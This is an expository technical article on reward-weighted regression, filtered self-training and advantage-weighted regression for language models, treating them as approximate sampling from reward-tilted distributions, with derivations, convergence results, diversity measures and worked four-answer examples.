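# Reward-weighted regression and filtered self-training as approximate sampling in proportion to reward

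## What it means to sample in proportion to reward

Reward-weighted regression and filtered self-training improve a generative model by training it on its own outputs. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring program gives each response a number, and the developer trains the model on those responses, giving the good ones extra weight or discarding the bad ones. Each cycle is called a round. Language-model developers use these methods routinely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the later stages of model training, describes the variant that keeps only top-scoring responses as very widely used but poorly documented, and cites OpenAI's WebGPT and Meta's Llama 2 Chat as examples of its use.

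The training step is ordinary fine-tuning, with the same loss developers use to teach a model to follow instructions. Mathematically, one ideal round produces exactly a reweighted copy of the model, in which better responses are more likely and the others keep some probability. Whether the model ends up with several good answers or just one depends on how closely real training matches that copy and on what happens over many rounds.

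### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model produces one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, each with some probability given the prompt and the text so far. The product of those probabilities is the probability of the whole response, so the model is a distribution over complete responses. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the model this way, which makes it much easier to reason about. We write π0(y|x) for the probability that the base model, meaning the model before the first round, gives response y to prompt x. The reward r(x,y) is a number scoring that response. It may come from a learned reward model, which predicts what people prefer, or from a verifier, which returns 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other. When we consider a single prompt, we can omit x.

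Standard reinforcement learning looks for the distribution π with the highest expected reward, Σ π(y)r(y), an objective with no term for variety. If one response scores highest, the optimum puts all its probability there. If several tie for the top, every way of splitting the probability among them is equally good, including putting it all on one. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that neither perfect exploration nor a perfect reward function would prevent it. They concede that for a task like translation one might want only the single best output, but reply that a full distribution also carries information about the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

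In a toy experiment in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to move across a square and stop somewhere, with four equally high peaks of reward. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common algorithm that compares each sample's reward with those of other samples for the same prompt) ended with all its probability at one peak. A variant that divides each reward by the density of nearby samples put 25.4%, 25.2%, 25.8% and 23.6% at the four peaks. GRPO had the higher average reward, 6.96 against 4.59, because it stayed close to the top of one peak, while a proportional sampler also has to stop at the lower-reward points around each peak. The experiment is too simple to show how quickly a language model collapses, but it does show that maximizing reward and sampling in proportion to it can lead to different results even when no peak is better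 than another.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) make a stronger claim in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that gradient training on expected reward inevitably collapses, even when outcomes tie in reward, because each outcome's update scales with its current probability. This claim is about the path training takes and doesn't follow from the optimum. Their own equation also gives no update when every outcome earns the same reward.

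### Three targets under one name

People use "in proportion to reward" for at least three different distributions:

- p(y) ∝ R(y), the reward outright
- p(y) ∝ π0(y)R(y), the base model times the reward
- p(y) ∝ π0(y)exp(r(y)/β), the base model times an exponential of the reward

The symbol ∝ means "divide by the total so that everything sums to one". R denotes a reward that is never negative, while r can be positive or negative. The two distributions that contain π0 are tilted targets, meaning the base model's distribution multiplied by a function of the reward and rescaled.

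*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced the GFlowNet, a method for sampling with p ∝ R directly. The motivating case was drug discovery, where the reward is an inexpensive proxy for a laboratory test. A chemist therefore wants a varied batch of promising molecules rather than a single molecule whose proxy score happens to be too high. Raising R to a higher power makes the sampler more selective.

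Sampling in proportion to reward works when nearly everything the sampler can build is a legitimate candidate. Taken literally, it fails for text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 strings of a thousand tokens, almost all of them gibberish. If a reward model gives gibberish even a millionth of the score it gives good prose, gibberish gets nearly all the probability. A verifier that gives wrong answers exactly zero avoids this problem, but then every correct string is equally likely, including a correct proof buried in irrelevant padding.

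Multiplying by π0 fixes the problem, since the base model already gives gibberish next to no probability. When R is a verifier, the target π0R is just the base model with its wrong answers removed. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, adopt it as the ideal target for reasoning models. Correct answers keep their relative probabilities, and of all distributions that contain only correct answers, this one is closest to the base model. (Closest in KL divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions.)

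The exponential target has a weighting temperature, β. A small β strongly favors the best responses, and a large one keeps the target close to the base model. π0R is the special case with r = log R and β = 1. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the exponential target unchanged but flattens π0R toward the base model, because rewards of 1 and 3 become 11 and 13, which are nearly equal weights. Doubling every reward sharpens the exponential target and has no effect on π0R. A learned reward model often has no natural zero, and π0R isn't well defined for such a reward until someone chooses one.

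The literature moves freely between these targets. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes sampling trajectories "in proportion to their rewards", but writes the target as exp(βr) and then adds the base model as a factor for training. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does the same. In both papers β multiplies the reward, so the value of 15 used in *FlowRL* is a weighting temperature of 1/15. Under that formula, and before *FlowRL*'s correction for response length, raising a response's standardized reward by one unit multiplies its weight by e^15, about 3.3 million. The algorithms may work well, but a reader who expects a response with twice the reward to appear twice as often will be badly wrong.

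### Where the exponential target comes from

The exponential may look like an arbitrary choice. It is in fact the exact solution to the problem that reinforcement learning from human feedback usually poses, which is to earn reward without straying far from the base model. Formally, choose the distribution q that maximizes

E_q[r] − β·KL(q‖π0), where KL(q‖π0) = Σ q(y) log( q(y)/π0(y) ).

The KL term is zero when q equals π0 and positive otherwise, so β acts as the price of departure. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a proof that takes a few lines. Let Z = Σ π0(y)exp(r(y)/β) be the normalizing total, and let p\*(y) = π0(y)exp(r(y)/β)/Z be the exponential target. Then

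Σ q·r − β Σ q·log(q/π0)
= −β Σ q·[ log(q/π0) − r/β ]
= −β Σ q·log( q / (π0·exp(r/β)) )
= −β·KL(q‖p\*) + β·log Z.

The last term doesn't depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = p\*, so p\* is the unique maximizer.

The result is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory papers by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and notes that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

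Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, point out that two responses with equal reward keep the probability ratio they had in the base model, since the same exponential multiplies both. If the base model is three times as likely to produce one correct proof as another, so is the target distribution. An exact optimizer would therefore preserve the variety among equally good answers, but it would not make their probabilities more equal.

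With a verifier, the exponential target approaches the filtered base model as β shrinks. Kruszewski and colleagues show that if the base model is right with probability Z, the share of wrong answers left in the target is exactly e^(−1/β)(1−Z) / (Z + e^(−1/β)(1−Z)). For a model that is right one time in five, the target is still wrong about 60% of the time at β = 1, but only about 0.02% of the time at β = 0.1. The strength of the reward's effect therefore depends heavily on β, which the term "KL-regularized" does not specify.

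A KL penalty also doesn't guarantee a varied target. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the choice of penalty determines the shape of the optimal distribution, so a model can be narrow because its target is narrow. In the conference version, they identify weak regularization and equal verifiable rewards as common settings where this happens. When correct answers receive equal rewards, the target preserves the ratios between their probabilities under the base model, so if the base model gives one correct answer much more probability than the others, a perfectly trained successor does too.

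### Why weighted fine-tuning heads for the target

Sampling directly from a tilted target is infeasible because normalizing it requires a sum over every possible response. But the base model is easy to sample from, and its samples are enough to approximate the target.

Let w(y) be the weight on a response: R(y), or exp(r(y)/β), or a verifier's 0 or 1. The tilted target is p\*(y) = π0(y)w(y)/Z, where Z is now the total for whichever weight is in use. Let πθ be the model in training. The forward KL from target to model is

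KL(p\*‖πθ) = Σ p\*(y) log p\*(y) − Σ p\*(y) log πθ(y).

Training can't change the first sum. Minimizing the divergence therefore means maximizing the second, and substituting the definition of p\* turns that sum into

(1/Z) Σ π0(y) w(y) log πθ(y).

This is an average over responses from the base model, so the developer can draw N responses y1, …, yN from it and approximate the average by (1/N) Σ w(yi) log πθ(yi), ignoring the constant 1/Z. This is the ordinary fine-tuning objective with each example multiplied by its weight. If the weights are 0 and 1, the developer just fine-tunes on the responses that pass the filter.

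Kruszewski and colleagues work this out for filtering by correctness. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats reward-weighted fine-tuning the same way and includes three well-known self-training methods, STaR, ReST and ReST-EM, in the family. The argument also applies beyond text. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) derives a weighted-likelihood method from the same divergence for diffusion models, which generate by removing noise step by step.

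Forward KL penalizes a model for giving low probability to outputs that are likely under the target. KL-regularized reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse KL, KL(πθ‖p\*), which penalizes the model for producing outputs that are unlikely under the target. A model that could match the target exactly would minimize both, but real models can't, so the choice of divergence affects which distribution they learn.

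An exact refit, in which training reproduces the weighted distribution perfectly, is also an idealization because the sample is finite. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and the developer draws four responses, there is a 99.6% chance that none will pass the filter. Kruszewski and colleagues add that a model can overfit a fixed pool of responses that passed.

A subtler problem is that Z differs from prompt to prompt. Ignoring Z is harmless for a single prompt, but across a training set it gives easy prompts more influence. A problem the base model solves 80% of the time leaves eight times as many responses after filtering as one it solves 10% of the time. Selecting the highest-scoring responses from the whole pool can be worse. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four responses each, the top five responses overall include two for one prompt and none for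 another.

### Four answers

To compare the methods, suppose a prompt has only four possible answers, A, B, C and D. The base model gives the highest probability to the worst answer, and C and D are equally good.

| Answer | Base probability π0 | Reward R | π0 × R | First-round target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.294 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.353 |
| C | 0.15 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.265 |
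| D | 0.05 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.088 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 1.70 | 1.000 |

The last column is the fourth divided by 1.70. Textbook rejection sampling would produce exactly this distribution. Among 1,000 sampled answers, we expect 500 A, 300 B, 150 C and 50 D. Each is kept with probability R/3, so a third of the As, two thirds of the Bs, and all the Cs and Ds remain. This leaves about 167, 200, 150 and 50 answers, in the proportions shown in the table. Lambert traces the name of the language-model method to this statistical procedure, but keeping the single best response per prompt is a different rule with a different target.

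Average reward rises from 1.70 to 2.06. A pure reward maximizer would get 3, however it split the probability between C and D. The tilted target keeps C three times as likely as D, as in the base model, and still produces A 29% of the time. These results are for a single round, and using the tilted distribution as the next base model compounds the weights.

### Measuring narrowing

Narrowing is a loss of variety among a model's responses to the same prompt. Different ways of measuring it can give conflicting results.

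Entropy, −Σ p(y) ln p(y), is the standard measure of variety for a known distribution, though it doesn't depend on which answers hold the probability. The base model in the table has an entropy of 1.14 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), about as much variety as 3.1 equally likely answers. Weighting by reward raised the entropy to 1.29 nats in the first-round target, because it took probability away from an overrepresented bad answer.

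Nobody can enumerate every possible response in real text, so researchers often average the entropy of each next-token choice instead. This average can mislead because a model can vary its wording a lot while varying the substance very little. Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared GRPO with a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate what it would write after seeing a correct solution. On science questions, the self-distilled model had higher token entropy than GRPO, but extra attempts solved fewer new problems than with GRPO.

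Distinct n-grams are an even cruder measure. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the score is the number of different n-grams divided by the total. It takes little compute and detects verbatim repetition, but it counts a paraphrase as new. Because long texts repeat common phrases, the score also tends to fall as responses get longer, even if the ideas are just as varied.

Counting distinct answers comes closer to measuring what people care about, but it requires a way to identify when two answers are the same. Nicolicioiu and colleagues built a task where this is easy. The model must find a path through a graph in which each branch consists of a concept, such as birds or fruits, and the score is the number of different concepts across 64 responses. Training with a bonus for variety clearly raised that score, but token entropy did not distinguish the models trained with the bonus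 from those trained without it.

However, a count doesn't reflect each answer's share, and it depends on the number of draws. Sixteen samples from the base model in the table will miss answer D 44% of the time, even though the model hasn't narrowed. The Gini–Simpson index, 1 − Σ p(y)², does reflect the shares. It is the probability that two independent draws differ, which is 0.635 for the base model. Kruszewski and colleagues apply this index to the steps of mathematical proofs.

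Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Given n samples of which c are correct, the usual estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) counts the ways to choose b items from a. Averaged over four science subjects, the Qwen3-8B model that Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained with GRPO scored 71.9% at pass@1 and 83.6% at pass@16. A self-distilled version scored slightly higher at pass@1, with 72.7%, but lower at pass@16, with 78.7%.

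But pass@k measures variety only indirectly. A model that repeats a single correct proof for each problem has a perfect score at every k. The slope of the pass@k curve depends on how success is spread over problems. Of two models with a pass@1 of 50%, one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@16 of 50%, while one that solves every problem half the time has a pass@16 of almost 100%.

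The easiest mistake is to pool responses to many prompts and measure the pile. For any model,

entropy of the pool = average entropy within a prompt + information the response carries about its prompt.

If a model gives one fixed answer to each of 100 equally common prompts, and every answer is different, the pooled entropy is high (ln 100, about 4.6 nats) even though the model never varies its answer to the same prompt. In the proof experiments of Kruszewski and colleagues, GRPO produced 16 identical responses to one problem, which pooling with other problems could easily have hidden. The reverse also happens when a model writes ten different stories for each prompt but uses the same handful of plots across all prompts. Detecting that repetition requires comparing responses across prompts, while narrowing in the sense used here shows up only in repeated samples from one prompt.

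## Reward-weighted regression: multiplying the model by the reward each round

Reward-weighted regression repeats the round described above, using each newly trained model to generate the samples for the next round. If π_n is the model after n rounds, the next round draws responses from π_n and trains π_{n+1} to maximize the sum of their log-probabilities, each weighted by the response's reward. Standard implementations then discard the responses and draw new ones from π_{n+1}, as Peng, Kumar and colleagues note in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019).

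The idea goes back to a "relative payoff procedure" that Hinton proposed in 1989. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) showed that, under certain conditions, the procedure always increases the average reward. This was surprising because the procedure doesn't follow the gradient of the reward and can change the parameters a lot in a single step. Their proof treats it as a form of expectation-maximization, a statistical method from 1977 that alternates between estimating hidden variables and refitting the model to those estimates.

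Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, generalized the argument and gave the method its name. Their version starts from a lower bound. Let J(π) = Σ π(y)R(y) be the average reward. For any distribution q over responses,

log J(π) ≥ Σ q(y) log( π(y)R(y)/q(y) ).

Choosing q proportional to π_n·R makes the two sides equal at π = π_n. Now hold q fixed and change π. The right side depends on π only through Σ q(y) log π(y), which is the weighted fine-tuning objective, so any improvement in that objective puts a higher floor under log J. Average reward therefore can't fall, even if the refit is crude, as long as the weighted log-likelihood doesn't fall and the sample is large enough to estimate it well. (ReST^EM, a later method for language models, takes its name from the same reasoning.)

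Peters and Schaal applied the method to robot arms. Their controller drew each motor command from a bell curve around a linear prediction, so the refit was a weighted linear regression. After about two hours of training, a simulated arm with three degrees of freedom could trace a figure eight using motor commands almost identical to the mathematically optimal ones. An arm with seven degrees of freedom took about six hours and tracked almost as well, though its commands were further from the optimum. In both cases the reward followed each action immediately, as it does when a reward model scores a whole response.

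### The update in closed form

*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) solves the refit exactly for problems with many steps. At each step, the model starts in a state s, takes an action a, may collect a reward and moves to a new state. For text, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token.

The solution uses two averages. Q_n(s,a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following π_n from then on. V_n(s) is the total reward to expect from state s before choosing an action, which is the average of Q_n(s,a) over the actions π_n might take. (Both totals usually discount later rewards.) The exact refit is

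π_{n+1}(a|s) = π_n(a|s) · Q_n(s,a) / V_n(s).

An action becomes more likely if it leads to more reward than the average action in that state, and less likely if it leads to less. Štrupl and colleagues also interpret an action's new probability as the fraction of the old model's expected return from that state that the action contributed. If a token contributed 40% of the expected return from some state, its new probability in that state is 40%.

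When only the finished response earns a reward, we can treat the whole response as one action. Q becomes R(y), V becomes the average reward μ_n = Σ π_n(y)R(y), and

π_{n+1}(y) = π_n(y) · R(y) / μ_n.

Reweighting whole responses gives the same result as reweighting token by token. Without discounting, the Q of a token equals the V of the text with that token added, so the intermediate terms cancel when we multiply the factors Q/V along a response, leaving R(y)/μ_n.

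### Later rounds use powers of the reward

Applying the update n times gives

π_n(y) ∝ π0(y) · R(y)^n.

Relative to the base model, the distribution after one round is proportional to the reward, and after two rounds it is proportional to the reward squared. After five rounds, a response with three times the reward of another has gained a factor of 3^5, or 243, over it.

Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, prove the same formula for image generators that gradually transform noise into a picture. They contrast two ways of training under exact fitting: fresh samples from each new model lead to π0R^n, while a fixed set of samples from the original model leads to π0R however long training continues. A developer who wants to sample in proportion to reward should therefore stop after one round or keep drawing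 training samples from the original model.

Repeating the update also has the same effect as lowering the weighting temperature. Since R^n = exp(n·log R), n exact rounds produce the exponential target for the reward log R with β = 1/n. Each extra round therefore weakens the penalty for departing from the base model, even though the developer hasn't changed any setting.

If a verifier gives only rewards of 0 and 1, R^n equals R, so exact rounds after the first change nothing. If a real model keeps changing over repeated rounds of filtering by correctness, the cause must be inexact refitting.

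### Why average reward rises

In the one-step case, we can calculate the exact improvement from each round. The new average reward is

μ_{n+1} = Σ π_{n+1}(y)R(y)
= Σ π_n(y)R(y)² / μ_n
= (μ_n² + Var_n) / μ_n
= μ_n + Var_n/μ_n.

The second line substitutes the update, and the third uses the fact that the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance. Var_n, the variance of the reward among responses from π_n, is never negative, so the average reward never falls. Štrupl and colleagues prove the corresponding result for many steps: V doesn't fall in any state, and it strictly rises wherever Q varies among the actions the model takes.

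Improvement stops when every response the model still produces has the same reward. This happens at the optimum, but also when a model always gives the same bad answer, because multiplying a probability of zero by the reward still gives zero.

A larger mean reward also slows improvement. Adding 10 to every reward in the four-answer example leaves the variance at 0.61 but raises the mean from 1.70 to 11.70, so the first round gains 0.05 instead of 0.36. It would take between six and seven rounds to shift the odds between the best and worst answers as much as one round did before. Štrupl and colleagues warn about this slowdown, which Dayan and Hinton had already observed. The slowdown is a practical problem because adding a constant is the obvious way to make negative rewards positive.

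### The four answers over many rounds

The table continues the earlier example, in which A, B, C and D have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 3.

| Rounds | A | B | C | D | Average reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 1.70 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.294 | 0.353 | 0.265 | 0.088 | 2.06 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 0.143 | 0.343 | 0.386 | 0.129 | 2.37 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.289 | 0.488 | 0.163 | 2.59 | 1.17 |
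| 5 | 0.009 | 0.164 | 0.621 | 0.207 | 2.82 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.731 | 0.244 | 2.97 | 0.67 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 3.00 | 0.56 |

Entropy rises in the first round, falls slightly in the second and then falls steadily. The probability of answer B also rises and then falls. Its reward of 2 is above the base model's average of 1.70, so B becomes more likely in the first round. That round raises the average to 2.06, so B becomes less likely in every later round. A middling answer gains probability only while its reward is above the model's current average.

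Whether variety grows at first depends on how the base model's probabilities relate to the reward. If the exponent n increases smoothly instead of in whole steps, entropy changes at a rate of −Cov(log π_n, log R). It rises while the more likely answers tend to have lower rewards, as in the example's base model, and falls once they tend to have higher rewards. If the base model's two most likely answers instead each had a reward of 3, the third a reward of 2 and the least likely a reward of 1, the first round would cut entropy from 1.14 to 1.01. Measuring variety after only one round could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same method, depending on the base model.

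C remains three times as likely as D in every round, and the model converges to the base model restricted to its highest-reward answers. It keeps some variety only because C and D have exactly the same reward.

A learned reward model seldom produces exact ties. If one response scores even slightly higher than the rest, it ends up with all the probability. This can be very slow. If one response scores 1% higher than another, the ratio of their probabilities takes about 70 rounds to double, and it barely changes in the first few.

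Fan and colleagues prove that when the reward is positive and has a single peak, exact rounds converge on the output at that peak. They tested this on Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, using a reward for how well the picture matched its caption. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, their method and two others all produced nearly identical images, which they take as confirmation of the theory. The formula alone doesn't easily explain one of their smaller experiments, in which they trained a generator of handwritten digits to produce only even ones, using a classifier's confidence as the reward. Every clearly drawn even digit should score close to the maximum, so exact rounds would preserve a mixture of them for a long time, yet without the penalty the variety collapsed here too. Their weights were exponential, exp(10r), which may have magnified tiny differences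 in the classifier's confidence. Inexact refits could also have caused the collapse.

### What convergence requires

For one prompt and a finite set of responses, convergence takes one line to prove. The odds of a response y against the best response y\* after n rounds are

(π0(y)/π0(y\*)) · (R(y)/R(y\*))^n,

which shrink to zero whenever R(y) < R(y\*). The harder question is what happens over many steps, where Q changes each time the model does. Štrupl and colleagues prove that the method still reaches an optimal policy, with value functions to match, under these conditions:

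- Rewards are strictly positive, and later ones carry a discount.
- The initial policy gives every action some probability.
- Every refit is exact, with no function approximation. In other words, each state's action probabilities can be set freely, without a neural network that has to share parameters among them.

The theorem also requires that the sets of states and actions be closed and bounded, and that rewards, transitions and the initial policy vary smoothly enough. It guarantees that probability ends up on the best actions, but does not determine how that probability divides among tied ones. The constant 3:1 ratio comes from the one-step formula.

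How fast this happens depends on the problem. With finitely many states and actions, the error shrinks at least geometrically. In an example with two actions worth 2 and 1, Štrupl and colleagues show that the gap roughly halves each round once the model is close to the optimum. With a continuous range of actions worth anything from 1 to 2, the gap shrinks more slowly, because there is always another action nearly as good as the best. After n rounds it is about 2/n, so the average is still about 0.02 short of the maximum after 100 rounds.

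Negative rewards break the method. A negative weight makes the optimizer lower a response's log-probability, which has no lower limit, so the objective can improve forever while the model gets worse. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* describes discarding negative examples as the simple remedy, since the objective then has an upper bound. Zero rewards are harmless for a single prompt if some responses earn more, but over many steps V can become zero, and the update divides by V. Štrupl and colleagues discuss ways to avoid this problem but don't give a full proof.

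Inexact refits are less damaging, at least in a simple setting. In *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied training that takes only S gradient steps each round before drawing new samples. When S is 1, this is REINFORCE, an algorithm that follows the gradient of expected reward, and when S is very large, it approaches the exact refit. They prove that training reaches the optimum for every fixed S if there are finitely many answers, each with its own adjustable score. The proof also assumes positive average rewards, a single best answer, unlimited samples and a small enough learning rate.

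More steps per round can even help. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, the best answer earned a reward of 1, the runner-up 0.7 and the rest 0.3, and the initial model almost never gave the best answer. REINFORCE improved quickly and then stalled near 0.7 for a long time, while training with 512 steps per round kept improving until the reward was nearly 1. A gradient step changes each answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so a common runner-up can crowd out a rare best answer, whereas an accurate refit always improves the best answer's odds against the others.

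For the same reason, partial refits don't preserve the ratio between tied answers. Starting from the four-answer base model, one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 raises C's advantage over D from 3:1 to about 3.4:1. Fitting the round's target to completion would bring it back to 3:1.

Function approximation is the biggest gap between the theorem and a language model. Changing a network's parameters to favor one response also affects its other responses, including those to other prompts. Štrupl and colleagues point out that fitting errors would matter most in states that the model visits often and that have high value, and they expect convergence to a local optimum at best. They demonstrated the method on a small grid of four rooms, with near-exact values and a separate set of probabilities for each square, so its smooth convergence there is weak evidence about neural networks. The lower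 bound from expectation-maximization still applies to a network, but it only rules out a decline in average reward.

### Can transforming the reward change the optimum?

Peters and Schaal needed positive weights, but their rewards were unbounded, so adding a constant could not make them all positive. They replaced each reward r with u(r), where u is strictly monotonic and nonnegative and has a constant integral, and said this would leave the optimal solution unchanged. They chose u(r) = τ·exp(−τr), so r acts as a cost to minimize. Adjusting τ during training made one small example converge four times faster.

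Štrupl and colleagues show that such transformations can change the optimum. In their counterexample, one action always gives a reward of 1. The other gives 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2/3, so the first action is better. If each reward r is replaced with 3^r, the first action's reward becomes 3 and the second's average becomes (2/3)·1 + (1/3)·9, or about 3.67. The second action is now better because the exponential gives extra weight to occasional high rewards.

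The same problem arises with Peters and Schaal's own formula, which has the finite integral they require and 3^r lacks. Suppose the safe action has a cost of 2, and the gamble has a cost of 1 a third of the time and 3 otherwise, averaging 7/3. With τ = log 3, the average transformed values of the safe action and the gamble are in the ratio 9 to 11, so the formula again favors the gamble despite its higher average cost. Štrupl and colleagues are right, and their convergence proof therefore allows only linear transformations, which require a known lower bound on the reward.

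The counterexample requires random rewards, though. If each response to a prompt has one fixed score, any strictly increasing transformation preserves the ranking and affects only the speed of convergence and the distributions along the way. Rewards are random when human raters disagree, or when an agent's tools and users behave unpredictably. A developer who collects several ratings of a response can largely avoid the problem by averaging them before applying the exponential. Applying it to each rating first would favor responses that divide the raters. This matters because exponential weights are common. Peng and colleagues present reward-weighted regression itself with weights of exp(R/β), which the convergence proof doesn't cover when rewards are random.

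## Advantage-weighted regression: exponential weights and their temperature

Advantage-weighted regression, which Peng and colleagues developed for controlling simulated bodies, gives each sample a weight of exp((r − V)/β). Here r is the response's reward, V is the average reward of the sampling model's responses to the prompt, and r − V is the response's advantage. The weights are always positive, so the method can handle negative rewards, and adding a constant to every reward has no effect because V rises by the same amount. The drawbacks are that the developer has to choose the temperature β and that the results are more sensitive to noise and to a few extreme samples.

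### Deriving the weights

Let μ be the sampling model, which generated the training responses. Peng and colleagues set out to maximize J(π) − J(μ), the improvement of the new model π over μ. If one prompt leads to one scored response, this is Σ π(y)(r(y) − V). Over many steps, the improvement is similarly the average advantage, under μ, of the actions the new model takes in the states it visits, as Kakade and Langford proved in 2002.

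Those states depend on the new model, which makes the objective hard to optimize. Peng and colleagues therefore substitute the states that μ visits. This approximation is good only while the two models are close, so they keep the average of KL(π‖μ) over states below a limit ε. If we treat a whole response as one action, the substitution is exact, because the prompts are the same whichever model answers them. The limit then only controls how far the model moves in a round.

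Turning the limit into a penalty with price β gives, for one prompt, the objective

Σ π(y)(r(y) − V) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y)/μ(y) ).

This is the KL-penalized objective from the first section, with μ in place of the base model and r − V in place of r. Its maximizer is therefore the exponential target

π\*(y) = μ(y) exp( (r(y) − V)/β ) / Z.

Z is again the normalizing total. The last step fits the network to π\* by weighted fine-tuning, which maximizes the average of exp((r − V)/β) · log πθ(y|x) over responses from μ.

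Strictly, β should follow from ε, since a tighter limit requires a larger β. But Peng and colleagues fixed β at 0.05 in every experiment. A fixed β doesn't enforce the original limit, so how much the policy changes each round depends on the rewards.

### What subtracting V does

For a single prompt, subtracting V multiplies every weight by the same factor, exp(−V/β). This factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, so an exact refit gives the same distribution with or without subtracting V.

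Subtracting V matters when one network is trained on many prompts. Suppose a second prompt has the same four answers as the running example, but with rewards of 6, 7, 8 and 8 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 3. At β = 1 and without V, the second prompt would have e^5, or about 148, times as much influence on training as the first. With V subtracted, the two prompts count equally.

Prompts can still differ in influence. A prompt's total weight is the average of exp((r − V)/β), which is 1 if all its responses earn the same reward and larger if they vary. For the four-answer prompt it is 1.39 at β = 1 and about 37 at β = 0.25. Some extra influence for varied prompts is reasonable, since the model can learn more from them, but a factor of 37 is large. The total weights differ because Peng and colleagues drop the factor 1/Z when they fit the network. *Flow Matching Policy Optimization with Mirror Descent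 and Entropy Constraints* (2026) keeps it in an otherwise similar derivation, which gives every prompt the same total weight.

### Repeated rounds lower the temperature

If each round samples from the latest model and refits exactly, n rounds give

π_n(y) ∝ π0(y) exp( n·r(y)/β ).

V changes from round to round but cancels each time. The result is the same as one round at temperature β/n, which *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves for language models. (Retraining on outputs that people choose can lower the effective temperature in much the same way.) For the four answers:

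| Rounds at β = 1 | Equivalent single-round β | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.397 | 0.132 | 2.35 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.601 | 0.200 | 2.76 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.006 | 0.069 | 0.694 | 0.231 | 2.92 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.729 | 0.243 | 2.97 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 3.00 |

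Weighting by the plain reward took ten rounds to reach an average of 2.97, but both methods converge to the base model restricted to its best answers. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves this convergence in general for exact KL-regularized steps.

The rule also applies to ordinary KL-regularized reinforcement learning when developers reset the reference, the model that the penalty keeps the policy close to. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes resetting it periodically, because otherwise the penalty comes to dominate the loss and the updates shrink. If training reached its optimum before every reset, n stages with a penalty coefficient of β would produce the same policy as one stage with β/n.

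Resetting the reference and shrinking the penalty give different results in real training, even though they have the same ideal optimum at every stage. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with keeping the original reference and using a penalty of β/i in stage i. The shrinking penalty did better than a constant one but worse than resets, perhaps because a recent reference keeps the model near the good region it has already found.

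### Effective sample size

With exponential weights, a large sample can carry very little information. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) uses to monitor reinforcement learning on language models. It equals the number of samples when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates.

In the four-answer example, the effective sample size is about 57% of the actual sample size at β = 1 and 21% at β = 0.25. It can't fall below 20%, because the base model gives one of the two best answers 20% of the time. If the best answer had a probability of one in a thousand, the effective sample size would fall toward 0.1% of the actual size as β shrank, and a developer with a thousand responses would be training on roughly one.

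Splitting the tilt over several rounds increases the effective sample size. Four rounds at β = 1 reach the same distribution as one round at β = 0.25, but their effective sample sizes are 57%, 76%, 91% and 97%, because each round after the first samples from a model that already gives better answers.

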